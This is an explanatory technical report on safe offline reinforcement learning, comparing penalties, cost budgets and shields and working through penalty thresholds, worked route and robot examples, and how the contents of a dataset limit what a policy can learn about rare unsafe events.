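# Penalties for unsafe events in offline reinforcement learning, and whether heavy penalties alone make a policy safe

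## Offline training, penalties and shields: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards, ordinarily by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the program instead learns from a fixed record of what a person or machine did in the past, before it takes any action itself. Hospitals and road traffic are typical settings because a half-trained program could cause harm by experimenting there. For the same reason, designers want some assurance that the finished program will do no harm. One common approach is a penalty, a large negative reward for every harmful event in training. Another is a shield, a separate component that checks each action the program proposes and blocks the dangerous ones.

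### States, actions and values

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in a state $s$, the learning program (the "agent") takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. The agent also receives a reward $r$, a number the designer chose to express the task. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard example of a cart with a pole hinged to it. The state includes the cart's position and the pole's angle and speed of rotation. The agent can push left, push right or leave the cart alone, and the reward is highest when the pole stands upright and still with the cart in the middle of its track.

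A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward or penalty a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. In tasks that end after a limited number of steps, the designer can set $\gamma = 1$, which removes discounting.

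Most of the methods in this field work through the action value, or Q-value. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. For the best possible policy the values obey a recursive equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

The optimal value of an action, $Q^*$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. Anyone who knew $Q^*$ exactly could follow the optimal policy by taking the action with the largest value in each state.

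### Learning from recorded transitions

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset of transitions, each of which records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The policy that produced the actions is called the behaviour policy, and it may be a doctor, a driver, an older controller or a mixture of these. The standard tutorial, *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), shows that an ordinary algorithm needs little change to run on such data. For example, Q-learning normally alternates between collecting new transitions and updating its value estimates, but the offline version loads the dataset at the start and collects nothing more.

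Each update takes one recorded transition and computes a target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, from the recorded reward and the current estimates for the next state. It then moves the estimate for the recorded action towards that target. If the record shows a robot rolling forward at the top of a staircase, falling, and receiving a reward of −100, repeated updates pull the value of rolling forward there down towards −100. But the penalty may not affect the value of the previous action. If the record also shows the robot turning away at the top of the stairs and earning 5, the maximum uses the 5, so driving up to the edge still looks reasonable. In a deterministic environment, a penalty lowers the value of earlier actions only if they lead to states with no good alternative.

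The same maximum is where offline training is most vulnerable to error. It is taken over every action in the next state, including actions that never appear in the data, and the neural network's values for those actions can be too high. An agent that learns by trial would sooner or later take an overvalued action and discover the error, but an offline learner cannot. Levine and colleagues describe the problem as one of counterfactual queries, "what if" questions about behaviour that differs from the behaviour in the data, which are unavoidable if the new policy is to do better than the old one. The cautious alternative is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, points out that this presumes the data came from an expert, whereas offline reinforcement learning can use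 mediocre data.

Despite its handicap, offline training is useful where trials would be dangerous. Levine and colleagues give medicine as the clearest case. Clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient and would not let a partly trained one do so, but hospitals already hold treatment histories in which the physicians' decisions can serve as the actions. Trials are also dangerous in driving. Offline training can also help when trials are slow or expensive, and a large archive may cover more situations than any affordable series of new trials would.

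### Two senses of "offline"

"Offline" also has a looser meaning, and the two are easy to confuse because the same paper can use both. When Schoellig and colleagues say that their tutorial concentrates on offline learning, they mean that data collection and learning happen before the controller goes into operation. Later, when discussing reinforcement learning, they use "offline" to mean learning from a fixed dataset with no access to the environment. A policy trained in a simulator and then used in a car is offline only in the looser sense.

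In this report, *fixed-dataset* training means training only on recorded transitions. *Train-then-deploy* training lets the agent act, usually in a simulator, but ends before deployment. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use fixed datasets, and their algorithm never executes a policy before the final deployment. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, used train-then-deploy training. They had a model of each system they studied, including a car that follows another car, and trained their agents on simulated runs. One of the car experiments used 12,000 training runs.

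The distinction matters for penalties because an agent in a simulator can crash as often as it likes and receive the penalty each time. In a fixed dataset, the penalty appears only where the behaviour policy got into trouble, which a careful human driver hardly ever does. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies datasets with no unsafe transitions, supplemented at most by a separate set of a hundred or fewer. If the training data contain no unsafe transitions, the penalty is never applied, so the policy learns nothing from it, however large it is. A good result from a simulator therefore cannot be assumed to carry over to recorded data. A good result on recorded data cannot be assumed to carry over to a simulator either, since a simulator can misrepresent the world in ways that a true record does not.

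"Batch reinforcement learning" is an older name for offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed dataset. Levine and colleagues avoid it because a "batch" can also mean one instalment of data in a process that goes on to gather more. "Off-policy" methods can learn from another policy's actions but often collect fresh data as well. Papers on shields use "offline" in other senses, unrelated to datasets. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calls the use of a shield offline when it guides learning, after which the designer may discard it, and online when it monitors the agent at run time. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), an offline shield is one that engineers compute ahead of time for every state.

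### Three meanings of "safe"

"Safe" is more ambiguous than "offline". Authors use it in at least three senses, so those who disagree about whether a method works are sometimes measuring different things.

In the weakest sense of "safe", a policy is safe if it causes few unsafe events on average, or fewer than before. An unsafe event is a transition into a state that the designer has declared must not occur, such as a collision. The rate is measured by counting these events over many runs. This is a good measurement, but it sets no threshold between safe and unsafe, so it can show at most that a policy is safer.

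Under budget safety, the designer assigns a cost to unsafe events and calls a policy safe if its expected total cost stays below a stated limit. This is the usual criterion in fixed-dataset work. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, reports results on DSRL, a benchmark of 38 tasks, and marks an agent as safe when its cost, scaled so that the limit equals 1, is below 1. This cost is averaged over three cost limits, three random seeds and 20 evaluation episodes. Averaging can hide runs that go far over the limit. With a budget of 10, a policy that incurs a cost of 5 on nine runs and 40 on the tenth has a mean of 8.5 and passes. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) therefore defines safety separately for trajectories and policies. A single trajectory is unsafe when its own cost exceeds the budget, while a policy is safe when its expected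 cost does not, so a safe policy can still produce unsafe trajectories.

Every-run safety, the strict meaning, requires that no unsafe event ever occur on any run. Brorholt and colleagues define a safe strategy as one whose every possible run stays inside the permitted states. Control engineers use the closely related idea of invariance, the property that a system which starts inside a given set never leaves it. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* also uses this strict meaning and requires the total cost to remain at zero. That requirement is the budget criterion with a budget of zero, because costs cannot be negative and so their expected total is zero only if the unsafe event has probability zero. The two criteria differ when the budget is above zero, and Schoellig and colleagues describe the budget formulation as giving up strict invariance in exchange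 for guarantees about long-run averages or probabilities.

A robot that falls once in ten thousand runs is safe by the low-rate standard and by most budgets, but unsafe by the every-run standard. Two engineers may disagree about whether heavy penalties made this robot safe and both be right, because they are using different standards.

"Safe" can also have a meaning that has little to do with harm. In "safe policy improvement", the problem Galesloot and colleagues start from, the goal is to find a new policy that with high probability gets at least about as much reward as the old one. That guarantee doesn't limit how often the new policy reaches an unsafe state, which is why Galesloot and colleagues add a shield.

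### Penalty, cost and shield

A penalty is a negative reward that the agent receives in training when an unsafe event occurs. Nothing else in the algorithm changes, which explains much of its appeal. In one task from Brorholt and colleagues, an agent has to keep a ball bouncing for 120 seconds. Each hit subtracts 1 from its reward, and letting the ball come to rest subtracts a further 1,000. The agent's only objective is the total, so the designer has in effect made letting the ball stop once as bad as a thousand hits. The penalty need not enter the final score. When Brorholt and colleagues compared penalties of different sizes, they left the penalty out of the reported performance and counted the unsafe events separately.

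A cost here is a signal that counts unsafe events and is kept separate from the reward. (Control engineers also use the word for any quantity a controller minimises, including hits of the ball.) Each recorded transition has both a reward and a cost, and training becomes a constrained problem. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the standard formulation, which maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit $\kappa$ and not letting the policy stray too far from the behaviour policy. To set $\kappa$, the designer has to decide how many dead balls are tolerable, rather than how many hits a dead ball is worth.

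A shield is a component outside the policy that blocks or replaces actions it classifies as unsafe, without changing the objective. It usually relies on a model of the environment, and each replacement counts as an intervention. Control engineers call such a component a safety filter. Brorholt and colleagues distinguish a pre-shield, which is already active while the agent learns, from a post-shield, which is added only after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the terms differently. Its pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions, while its post-shield waits for the agent's choice and overwrites it if necessary, in training or afterwards. We use Brorholt and colleagues' definitions here because the relevant distinction for a network trained offline is when the shield is added. A shield can aim at every-run safety,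 which a penalty does not express, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. If the model wrongly classes a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it.

### The route example

A robot can take either of two routes to its destination. The short route earns a reward of 10, but with probability 0.01 the robot falls, earns nothing and incurs the penalty. The long route earns 8 and cannot lead to a fall. There is no discounting.

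Only the long route is safe if the robot must avoid falling in every run, but both routes are safe if one fall in fifty runs is allowed. The robot's designer controls only the size of the penalty and hopes it will lead the trained policy to choose the long route.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated drone that faced a similar choice and was trained before it was deployed. It had to carry a package past buildings, with a 5 per cent chance in each cell that the wind would push it off course. The reward function resembled that of a companion experiment in which safety violations earned a negative reward. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest path, which had a relatively high risk of collision. With a shield that tolerated no risk, it took the longest path and earned less reward. The negative reward may have been too small, and a larger one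 might have sent the unshielded drone round the buildings as well. Schoellig and colleagues doubt that reward design can guarantee safe behaviour, though they grant that it encourages it. But a designer can always raise the penalty further, so the question remains whether a large enough penalty would make the trained policy safe.

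## Defining the unsafe event and choosing the size of the penalty

In the route example, a large enough penalty does make the long route the better choice, and the required size is easy to work out. If a fall costs $P$, a robot on the short route earns 10 with probability 0.99 and loses $P$ with probability 0.01. Its expected total is

$$0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times P = 9.9 - 0.01P.$$

The long route is worth 8, so it is better only if $0.01P$ is more than 1.9, which means $P$ must exceed 190. This value is the penalty threshold. Above it, the optimal policy avoids the unsafe event as far as possible, and at exactly 190 the two routes tie.

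Now suppose the robot falls on the short route with probability 0.001. The route is worth $9.99 - 0.001P$, and the threshold rises to 1,990. For a fall probability of $q$ the threshold is $2/q - 10$, so a one-in-a-million accident needs a penalty of almost two million on a trip worth at most 10. Rarer accidents need larger penalties because the agent weights the penalty by its probability, while it collects the short route's extra 2 points on nearly every trip. The formula doesn't include the harm a fall would do, so a designer who bases the penalty on that harm may set it above or below the threshold.

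Small errors in the estimated risk matter when the penalty is near the threshold. A designer who believes the risk is 0.01 might choose a penalty of 200 to leave some margin. If the true risk is 0.008, the threshold is 240, so the optimal policy takes the short route on every trip.

A penalty above the threshold doesn't always eliminate falls either. If the robot can also fall on the long route, with probability 0.001, that route is worth $7.992 - 0.001P$ and the threshold is 212. Above 212, the optimal policy takes the long route and still falls once in a thousand trips, however large the penalty is.

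### Which event to label

The designer first has to decide which transitions carry the penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the examples of a robot colliding rapidly with itself or its surroundings, a car on the wrong side of the road and a spike in a patient's blood glucose. In most of the paper's simulated tasks, the unsafe event was a legged robot falling over.

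An unsafe event often becomes unavoidable before it happens. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with two cars approaching a pedestrian. The first is so close and fast that it could not stop in time even if it braked immediately, while the second still has room to slow down. They call the first car's state irrecoverable. The viable set, which control theorists call the viability kernel, consists of the states from which some sequence of actions avoids all unsafe events from then on.

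The designer doesn't have to mark the irrecoverable states. The first car has no good alternative left, so exact value learning passes the penalty back to the decision that put the car there. But discounting shrinks the penalty at each step back, and the agent may collect ordinary rewards on the way to the collision. The penalty therefore has to be larger when the delay between the point of no return and the labelled event is longer.

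For this reason, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, advise penalising the earlier state when one doomed state leads to another. For the car, the label would be "too fast to stop" instead of "collision". Applying that label requires knowing braking distances, and if it is too broad, it also penalises harmless driving.

A designer can also label a warning sign as unsafe, even if it doesn't always lead to an accident. If the robot on the short route stumbles ten times for every fall, and never stumbles on the long route, a penalty of 19 per stumble has the same expected total as a penalty of 190 per fall. Stumbles also appear ten times as often in the recorded data. But the agent now minimises stumbles instead of falls, so it would favour a behaviour that avoids many stumbles but causes one fall.

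### One charge, a permanent charge or the end of the episode

Massiani and colleagues charge the penalty once, when the system enters the failure set, and then move the system to a sink state where nothing more happens. Thomas and colleagues make the unsafe state absorbing, which means that the agent stays there forever and receives $-C$ at every step. The discounted sum of those charges is

$$-C\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = -\frac{C}{1-\gamma},$$

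so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a permanent charge of 1 equals a single charge of 100. The two forms are interchangeable as long as the designer remembers the conversion. Someone who copies a value of $C$ from one paper into code that charges it once will be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

A third option is to end the episode at the unsafe event, with or without a penalty. If ordinary steps give positive rewards, ending the episode is itself a punishment, because the agent loses all later rewards. Thomas and colleagues removed the "alive bonus", a constant reward for each step the robot stays upright, from their walking tasks because it implicitly encodes the safety objective.

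If ordinary steps earn negative rewards, an agent can get a higher return by ending the episode early, even through failure. Designers often subtract a little reward at every step to make an agent hurry, which can unintentionally encourage it to fail. For example, an agent that loses 1 per step indefinitely, at $\gamma = 0.99$, has a discounted return of −100. If it can fall immediately and incur only the penalty, falling is optimal for any penalty below 100.

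Massiani and colleagues give an example of this. A robot on a shelf loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where the losses stop. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 unit of reward per unit of time while falling and then breaks on the ground. The shelf takes five units of time to cross, and the discounting time constant $\tau$ is 1, so a reward one unit of time away counts for 37 per cent of its value. If the fall lasts one unit of time, their formula gives a threshold of about 4.4. If it lasts five, the threshold rises to about 295.

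Changing how far ahead the robot looks does not reliably help. With the one-unit fall, the threshold is about 59 at $\tau = 0.2$, because a penalty one unit away has little weight when the robot looks only a short way ahead. The threshold drops to 4.4 at $\tau = 1$ but rises to about 5.4 at $\tau = 10$, because looking further ahead gives more weight to the losses from crossing the shelf.

*MOPA*, a proposal for safe learning from stored experience, builds on early termination. It defines a version of the task that ends when the agent breaks a constraint, and this version has the same optimal value function as the constrained problem. Such an equivalence depends on the value assigned to ending. If ending has a value of 0 and every step earns −1, the optimal policy in the version that ends early is to break the constraint immediately, which the constrained problem forbids.

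### Thresholds for deterministic environments

The route example has one decision and known probabilities, but Thomas and colleagues derive a threshold for long tasks in which the designer knows much less. They assume that the environment is deterministic, that every reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that a violation occurs at most $H$ steps after the action that makes it unavoidable. For the car, the time needed to brake to a standstill bounds $H$.

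The proof compares the best possible outcome of an unsafe action with the worst possible outcome of a safe one. At best, the unsafe action brings the maximum reward for $H$ steps and then the permanent charge:

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

A safe action leaves the agent in a state from which it can avoid violations forever, so at worst it brings the minimum reward forever, $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Every safe action beats every unsafe one if the first quantity is smaller than the second, and rearranging gives

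$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ must exceed about 0.11 per step for a delay of 10 steps and 1.73 for a delay of 100. These penalties are much smaller than the thousands that the route example can require, because an unsafe action in a deterministic environment always leads to a violation.

Under the formula, negative step rewards require a larger penalty. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, all policies that run forever lose the same 100 points, so their ranking does not change. But the required $C$ for a delay of 10 steps rises from 0.11 to 1.11, and the equivalent one-time penalty rises from about 11 to about 111. A one-time penalty of 50 is therefore sufficient before the shift, but the theorem does not cover it afterward.

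Massiani and colleagues prove a more general result, also for deterministic systems with bounded rewards and a bounded time to failure. For any penalty above some finite $p^*$, every optimal policy keeps the system in the viable set forever if it starts there, and is the best of all the policies that do so.

As the penalty grows, the value of a doomed state falls without limit, because every policy starting there eventually incurs the penalty. The value of a viable state cannot fall below the return of the best safe policy, because the agent can always choose a policy that never incurs the penalty. At some finite penalty, every move out of the viable set is therefore worth less than any move that stays inside it. Increasing the penalty beyond that point does not change the values of viable states, so it does not harm the optimal policy.

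Their formula for discrete time uses separate reward bounds for different groups of states. With the overall bounds in their place, a sufficient single charge is

$$P > \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[r_{\max}\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right],$$

where $T$ is the longest time from a doomed state to failure and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, with $V_{\min}$ set to 0 as the worst case, the two results give similar figures. The remaining differences come from how the papers count the first and last steps.

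| Discount factor | Longest delay (steps) | Thomas and colleagues, charge per step | The same as a single charge | Massiani and colleagues, single charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 | 12.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 | 177 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 | 22.9 |
| 0.9 | 100 | about 37,600 | about 376,000 | about 418,000 |

The last row combines a long delay with a low discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty a hundred steps away is multiplied by less than 0.00003, so it has to be enormous to affect the policy. Raising the discount factor or labelling an earlier event as unsafe is better than using such a large penalty.

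These figures are sufficient for any rewards within the bounds, but the actual threshold depends heavily on how the rewards are assigned. Massiani and colleagues computed it for a simplified satellite that can crash or drift out of radio range. With a reward of 1 for reaching the equilibrium point and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty was enough. The threshold rose to 111 when they rewarded the satellite for being near the right distance at any speed, because a satellite moving too fast to avoid failure could still collect reward as it passed through that band. With a reward function that instead subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, the threshold was 136. A designer who cannot calculate the threshold can still lower it by not rewarding states where failure is already unavoidable and not subtracting reward for ordinary behaviour in safe states.

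### Random accidents and the Minmax penalty

Neither theorem covers the route example, where the same action sometimes leads to a fall and sometimes doesn't. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to random disturbances if the viable set is replaced by the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever disturbances occur. The robot's starting point is in that set because the robot can take the long route. If no such states exist, they expect penalties to harm the performance of the optimal policy and recommend a limit on risk.

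Thomas and colleagues sketch their own extension in an appendix. They choose a risk level $p$ and call an action safe if suitable later behaviour can keep the probability of a violation below $p$. They assume that any other action leads to a violation within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their penalty has $q\gamma^H - p$ in a denominator, so the derivation works only if $q\gamma^H > p$. Yet they also remark that $q$ cannot exceed $p$. If that were true, no penalty would satisfy their inequality when rewards are non-negative. But $q$ can exceed $p$ when there is a gap between the available risks. For example, the robot can choose only between fall probabilities of 0 and 0.01, so if $p = 0.005$, then $q = 0.01$. A driver who can choose any speed has no such gap, so the derivation gives no threshold in that case.

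Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, treat randomness as the normal case. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy safe regardless of the task rewards. A policy is "safe" if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state. They bound this penalty using two properties of the environment, its diameter and its controllability. The diameter is the longest expected time an agent can take to reach an end state. Controllability is the smallest nonzero difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of ending in an unsafe state.

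A short argument shows why these two quantities matter. If the rewards range from $r_{\min} \le 0$ to $r_{\max} \ge 0$, two policies can differ in total task reward by at most $(r_{\max} - r_{\min})D$, where $D$ is the diameter. If the riskier policy adds at least $\Delta$ to the probability of an unsafe ending, the penalty costs it at least $\Delta P$ more. The safer policy therefore wins whenever

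$$P > \frac{(r_{\max} - r_{\min})\,D}{\Delta}.$$

For the two routes, with rewards between 0 and 10, a single step and $\Delta = 0.01$, the bound is 1,000. This is safe but more than five times the true threshold of 190, because the bound must also cover the case where the long route earns a reward of 0.

A bound that is too large can slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues learned optimal policies for a small chain-walk task under a range of penalties and recorded the failure rate and the number of steps to convergence. Penalties that were too small could leave the behaviour unsafe, but raising them too far could lengthen learning. Thomas and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they fixed $C$ by hand. A larger $C$ led to substantially fewer violations, but total reward rose more slowly.

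Those agents learned by trial and error, and Thomas and colleagues attribute part of the slowdown to more cautious exploration. A learner with a fixed dataset doesn't explore, so it avoids that part of the slowdown. Massiani and colleagues describe another drawback, which still applies with a fixed dataset. A very large penalty can make the numerical problem ill-conditioned, so that small errors in the calculation produce large errors in the answer. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to be the best choice in practice, even though their theorem permits any larger one.

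Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that accurately estimating this smallest penalty, the Minmax penalty, is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for every large environment. Their algorithm estimates a penalty from the agent's learned values. In a grid world with lava, agents trained this way learned a short or a long safe path to the goal depending on how noisy their movements were. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot navigation tasks, the learned policies were safer than those of the competing methods and still reached their goals when they could do so safely.

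*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, a follow-up by Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), reduces the procedure to one line. The agent tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty. The rule works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune. In the experiments, the agents learned safe policies in complex continuous control tasks.

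However, the rule has no term for the probability of the accident. In the route example, the state values would lie between 0, for a finished trip, and about 9.9, so the penalty would be about 10 when it needs to exceed 190. A run of early falls could lower the lowest estimate and raise the penalty, but then the robot's eventual route would depend on luck. A rule of this kind is most likely to set the penalty too low when accidents are rare.

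### A penalty is not a budget

All of these thresholds aim at the lowest achievable risk, whereas budget safety permits some. Suppose the robot's owner accepts 0.005 falls per trip, one in two hundred. The best policy then takes the short route half the time. It falls with probability 0.005 and earns

$$0.5 \times 9.9 + 0.5 \times 8 = 8.95$$

per trip, against 8 for a robot that always takes the long route.

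No fixed penalty makes that mixture the only optimal policy. Below 190, the only optimal policy is to take the short route every time, which exceeds the budget by a factor of two. Above 190, it is to take the long route every time, which earns 0.95 less reward than the budget allows. At exactly 190, both routes and every mixture of them are worth 8, so the training objective does not favour the half-and-half policy over always taking the short route.

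Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a smaller example. The agent can stay put and earn nothing, or earn 1 and fail. Under their risk limit and discount factor, the best permitted policy takes the failing action 10 per cent of the time. That policy is optimal only when the penalty is 10, and at that penalty it is also optimal to take the failing action at any other frequency, even every time.

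The example is consistent with strong duality, a standard theorem under which some penalty exists for which at least one policy solves both the penalised problem and the constrained problem. A training algorithm may return any policy that solves the penalised problem, and many of those policies exceed the limit. This can't happen with a limit of zero and a penalty above the threshold, because the best safe policy doesn't need to mix and every unsafe policy is strictly worse than it.

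The choice between a penalty and a budget therefore depends on what the designer means by "safe". Nangue Tasse and colleagues object to budgets because earlier constrained methods usually allow a large total cost, such as 25, and so generally fail to minimise the probability of an unsafe ending. This objection is fair if the aim is as few accidents as possible, but it doesn't help the robot's owner, who has accepted one fall in two hundred trips and wants the extra reward. For this owner, the cost has to stay separate from the reward, as in the method from *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025), which trains on fixed data under a limit on cumulative cost.

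### Exact optimality and finite data

Thomas, Massiani, Nangue Tasse and their colleagues all prove results about the exactly optimal policy in the true environment. A program that learns from a finite dataset has only an approximate policy for the environment as it appears in the data, so several of the assumptions behind the penalty thresholds fail.

One assumption is that the designer can supply the numbers in the formulas. The designer usually knows the reward limits, having chosen them, but usually doesn't know the longest delay before an unavoidable violation, the lowest value of a viable state, or the controllability of the environment. Thomas and colleagues treat the delay as a setting, and in their experiments 10 steps worked slightly better than 5. Allowing for longer delays would mean predicting further ahead with their learned model, whose errors accumulate with every step.

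The thresholds also assume that the learner knows the true probabilities. A learner that estimates the fall probability as $\hat q$ chooses the long route only if $\hat q\,(P + 10)$ exceeds 2. With a penalty of 200, this requires an estimate above 0.0095, barely below the true value of 0.01, so a slight underestimate makes the robot take the short route. With a penalty of 1,000, an estimate of 0.002 is enough. This tolerance for underestimated risk is a good argument for setting the penalty well above the threshold. No penalty, however large, helps if the estimate is zero, as it will be when the record contains no falls.

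A heavy penalty also magnifies errors in the other direction. Suppose a faulty sensor reports one fall in fifty trips on the long route. The learner then estimates that the long route is twice as dangerous as the short one, and every increase in the penalty widens the short route's apparent advantage.

Thomas and colleagues prove a theorem for an imperfect model of the environment. It requires the model to predict a set of possible next states that always contains the true one. The learner gives each action a pessimistic value, based on the worst state in the set. If some action has a pessimistic value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe.

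The condition is harder to meet the further the agent is from its data. In unfamiliar states the set must be large to be sure of containing the truth, so the worst case is bad for every action and the theorem may not apply to any of them. Thomas and colleagues' practical algorithm uses the average over several models instead, because the worst case was too conservative and hampered exploration. It caused a fraction of the violations of the model-free methods they compared it with, at similar or better reward. This result concerns "safe" in the sense of a low rate of violations, and the theorem doesn't cover the averaged version.

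The last assumption in Massiani and colleagues' proof is that the values of viable states are independent of the values of doomed ones, so the penalty can lower the values of doomed states without changing the others. This is possible with a table that has a separate entry for every state. A neural network computes all its values from the same parameters, so an update that lowers the value of a doomed state can also lower the values of viable states that resemble it, or leave the doomed state's value too high. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not hold for neural networks, and they leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in that case.

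## Checking what the dataset can teach about unsafe events

A penalty can't help if the dataset contains no unsafe events. Even if it contains some, a larger penalty doesn't change the training targets for an action with no unsafe event near it in the data. A neural network can generalize a penalty from one situation to a similar one, but only if the unsafe event appears somewhere in the data.

Work on safe offline learning often assumes that the dataset includes unsafe events. For instance, the problem statement in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* assumes a dataset with both safe and unsafe trajectories. A designer can check this assumption by counting the unsafe trajectories, and the route example shows how much the count matters.

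### Two hundred recorded trips

Suppose the robot's dataset holds 200 trips by the short route, and enough trips by the long route to establish its value of 8. The true risk of a fall on the short route is 0.01, so the record should contain about two falls, but the actual number $k$ depends on luck:

$$\Pr(k) = \binom{200}{k}\, 0.01^k\, 0.99^{200-k}.$$

A learner that uses plain averages values the short route at

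$$10 - \frac{k\,(P+10)}{200},$$

where $P$ is the penalty, and takes the short route if this is more than 8.

| Recorded falls | Probability | Short route's average, $P = 300$ | Short route's average, $P = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 8.45 | 4.95 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 6.90 | −0.10 |
| 3 or more | 32.3% | 5.35 or less | −5.15 or less |

A penalty of 300 is above the true threshold of 190, so the optimal policy takes the long route. The learner still takes the short route if the record contains zero or one fall, which happens with a probability of 40.5 per cent.

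At a penalty of 1,000, a single recorded fall changes the learner's choice, and the chance of the wrong route drops to 13.4 per cent. Raising the penalty does not lower it further, because every penalty above 390 produces the same choices in this example.

Only more data can reduce the remaining 13.4 per cent chance that the record contains no falls. That chance drops below 5 per cent at 299 trips and below 1 per cent at 459. If the robot fell once in a thousand trips instead of once in a hundred, the designer would need 2,995 trips to get below 5 per cent.

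Even these numbers hold only if the recorded trips resemble the ones the robot will make later. Suppose the robot falls on one in ten rainy trips and never in dry weather, and the human operator mostly avoided the short route in the rain. If only two of the 200 recorded trips were rainy, there is an 81 per cent chance that neither includes a fall. The dataset would then contain 200 trips without an accident, but 198 of them were made in dry weather and provide no evidence about how often the robot falls in the rain.

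### Safe behaviour without a penalty

A record without accidents can also be a good sign. If the behaviour policy never fell because it avoided dangerous places, a learner that keeps to the recorded behaviour will avoid them too. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that this effect can be strong enough to make the reward almost irrelevant.

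They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with wrong ones and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the result. One version set every reward to zero, another made each reward a random number between 0 and 1, and a third used the negative of the true reward.

One of their tasks was the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward quickly without falling. A run ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. For the wrong-reward versions, Li and colleagues also deleted the transitions in which the robot fell, so the training data contained neither a useful reward nor a fall. In one dataset the recorded runs lasted 457 steps on average, and a policy trained by behaviour cloning lasted 541. ATAC, a pessimistic offline algorithm, produced policies that lasted at least 997 steps on average with each of the three wrong rewards. With the true reward and the falls still deleted,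 its policies lasted 840 steps.

The result for the negated reward is the most surprising, because the true reward includes an alive bonus and negating it should favour an early fall. But the data no longer contained any falls, and ATAC avoids behaviour absent from them.

In offline reinforcement learning, pessimism means lowering the estimated value of actions that are rare or absent in the data. Li and colleagues illustrate its effect in a small grid world with a key and some lava. Recordings ended early if the agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Their pessimistic learner started from the lowest possible values, so it treated a short recording as if the worst had happened after it ended. It therefore preferred the behaviour with the longest recordings, which were the ones that reached the key. It found the key with each of the three wrong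 rewards, while behaviour cloning failed.

Their theorem makes the idea general. Let $c_\mu(s,a)$ be 1 if the action $a$ in state $s$ lies outside the data and 0 otherwise. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm, trained on any reward $\tilde r$ from a given class, approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{c_\mu} \le 0,$$

where $V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ and $V^\pi_{c_\mu}$ are the expected discounted totals of $\tilde r$ and $c_\mu$ under policy $\pi$. In words, it looks for the highest reward among the policies that never leave the data.

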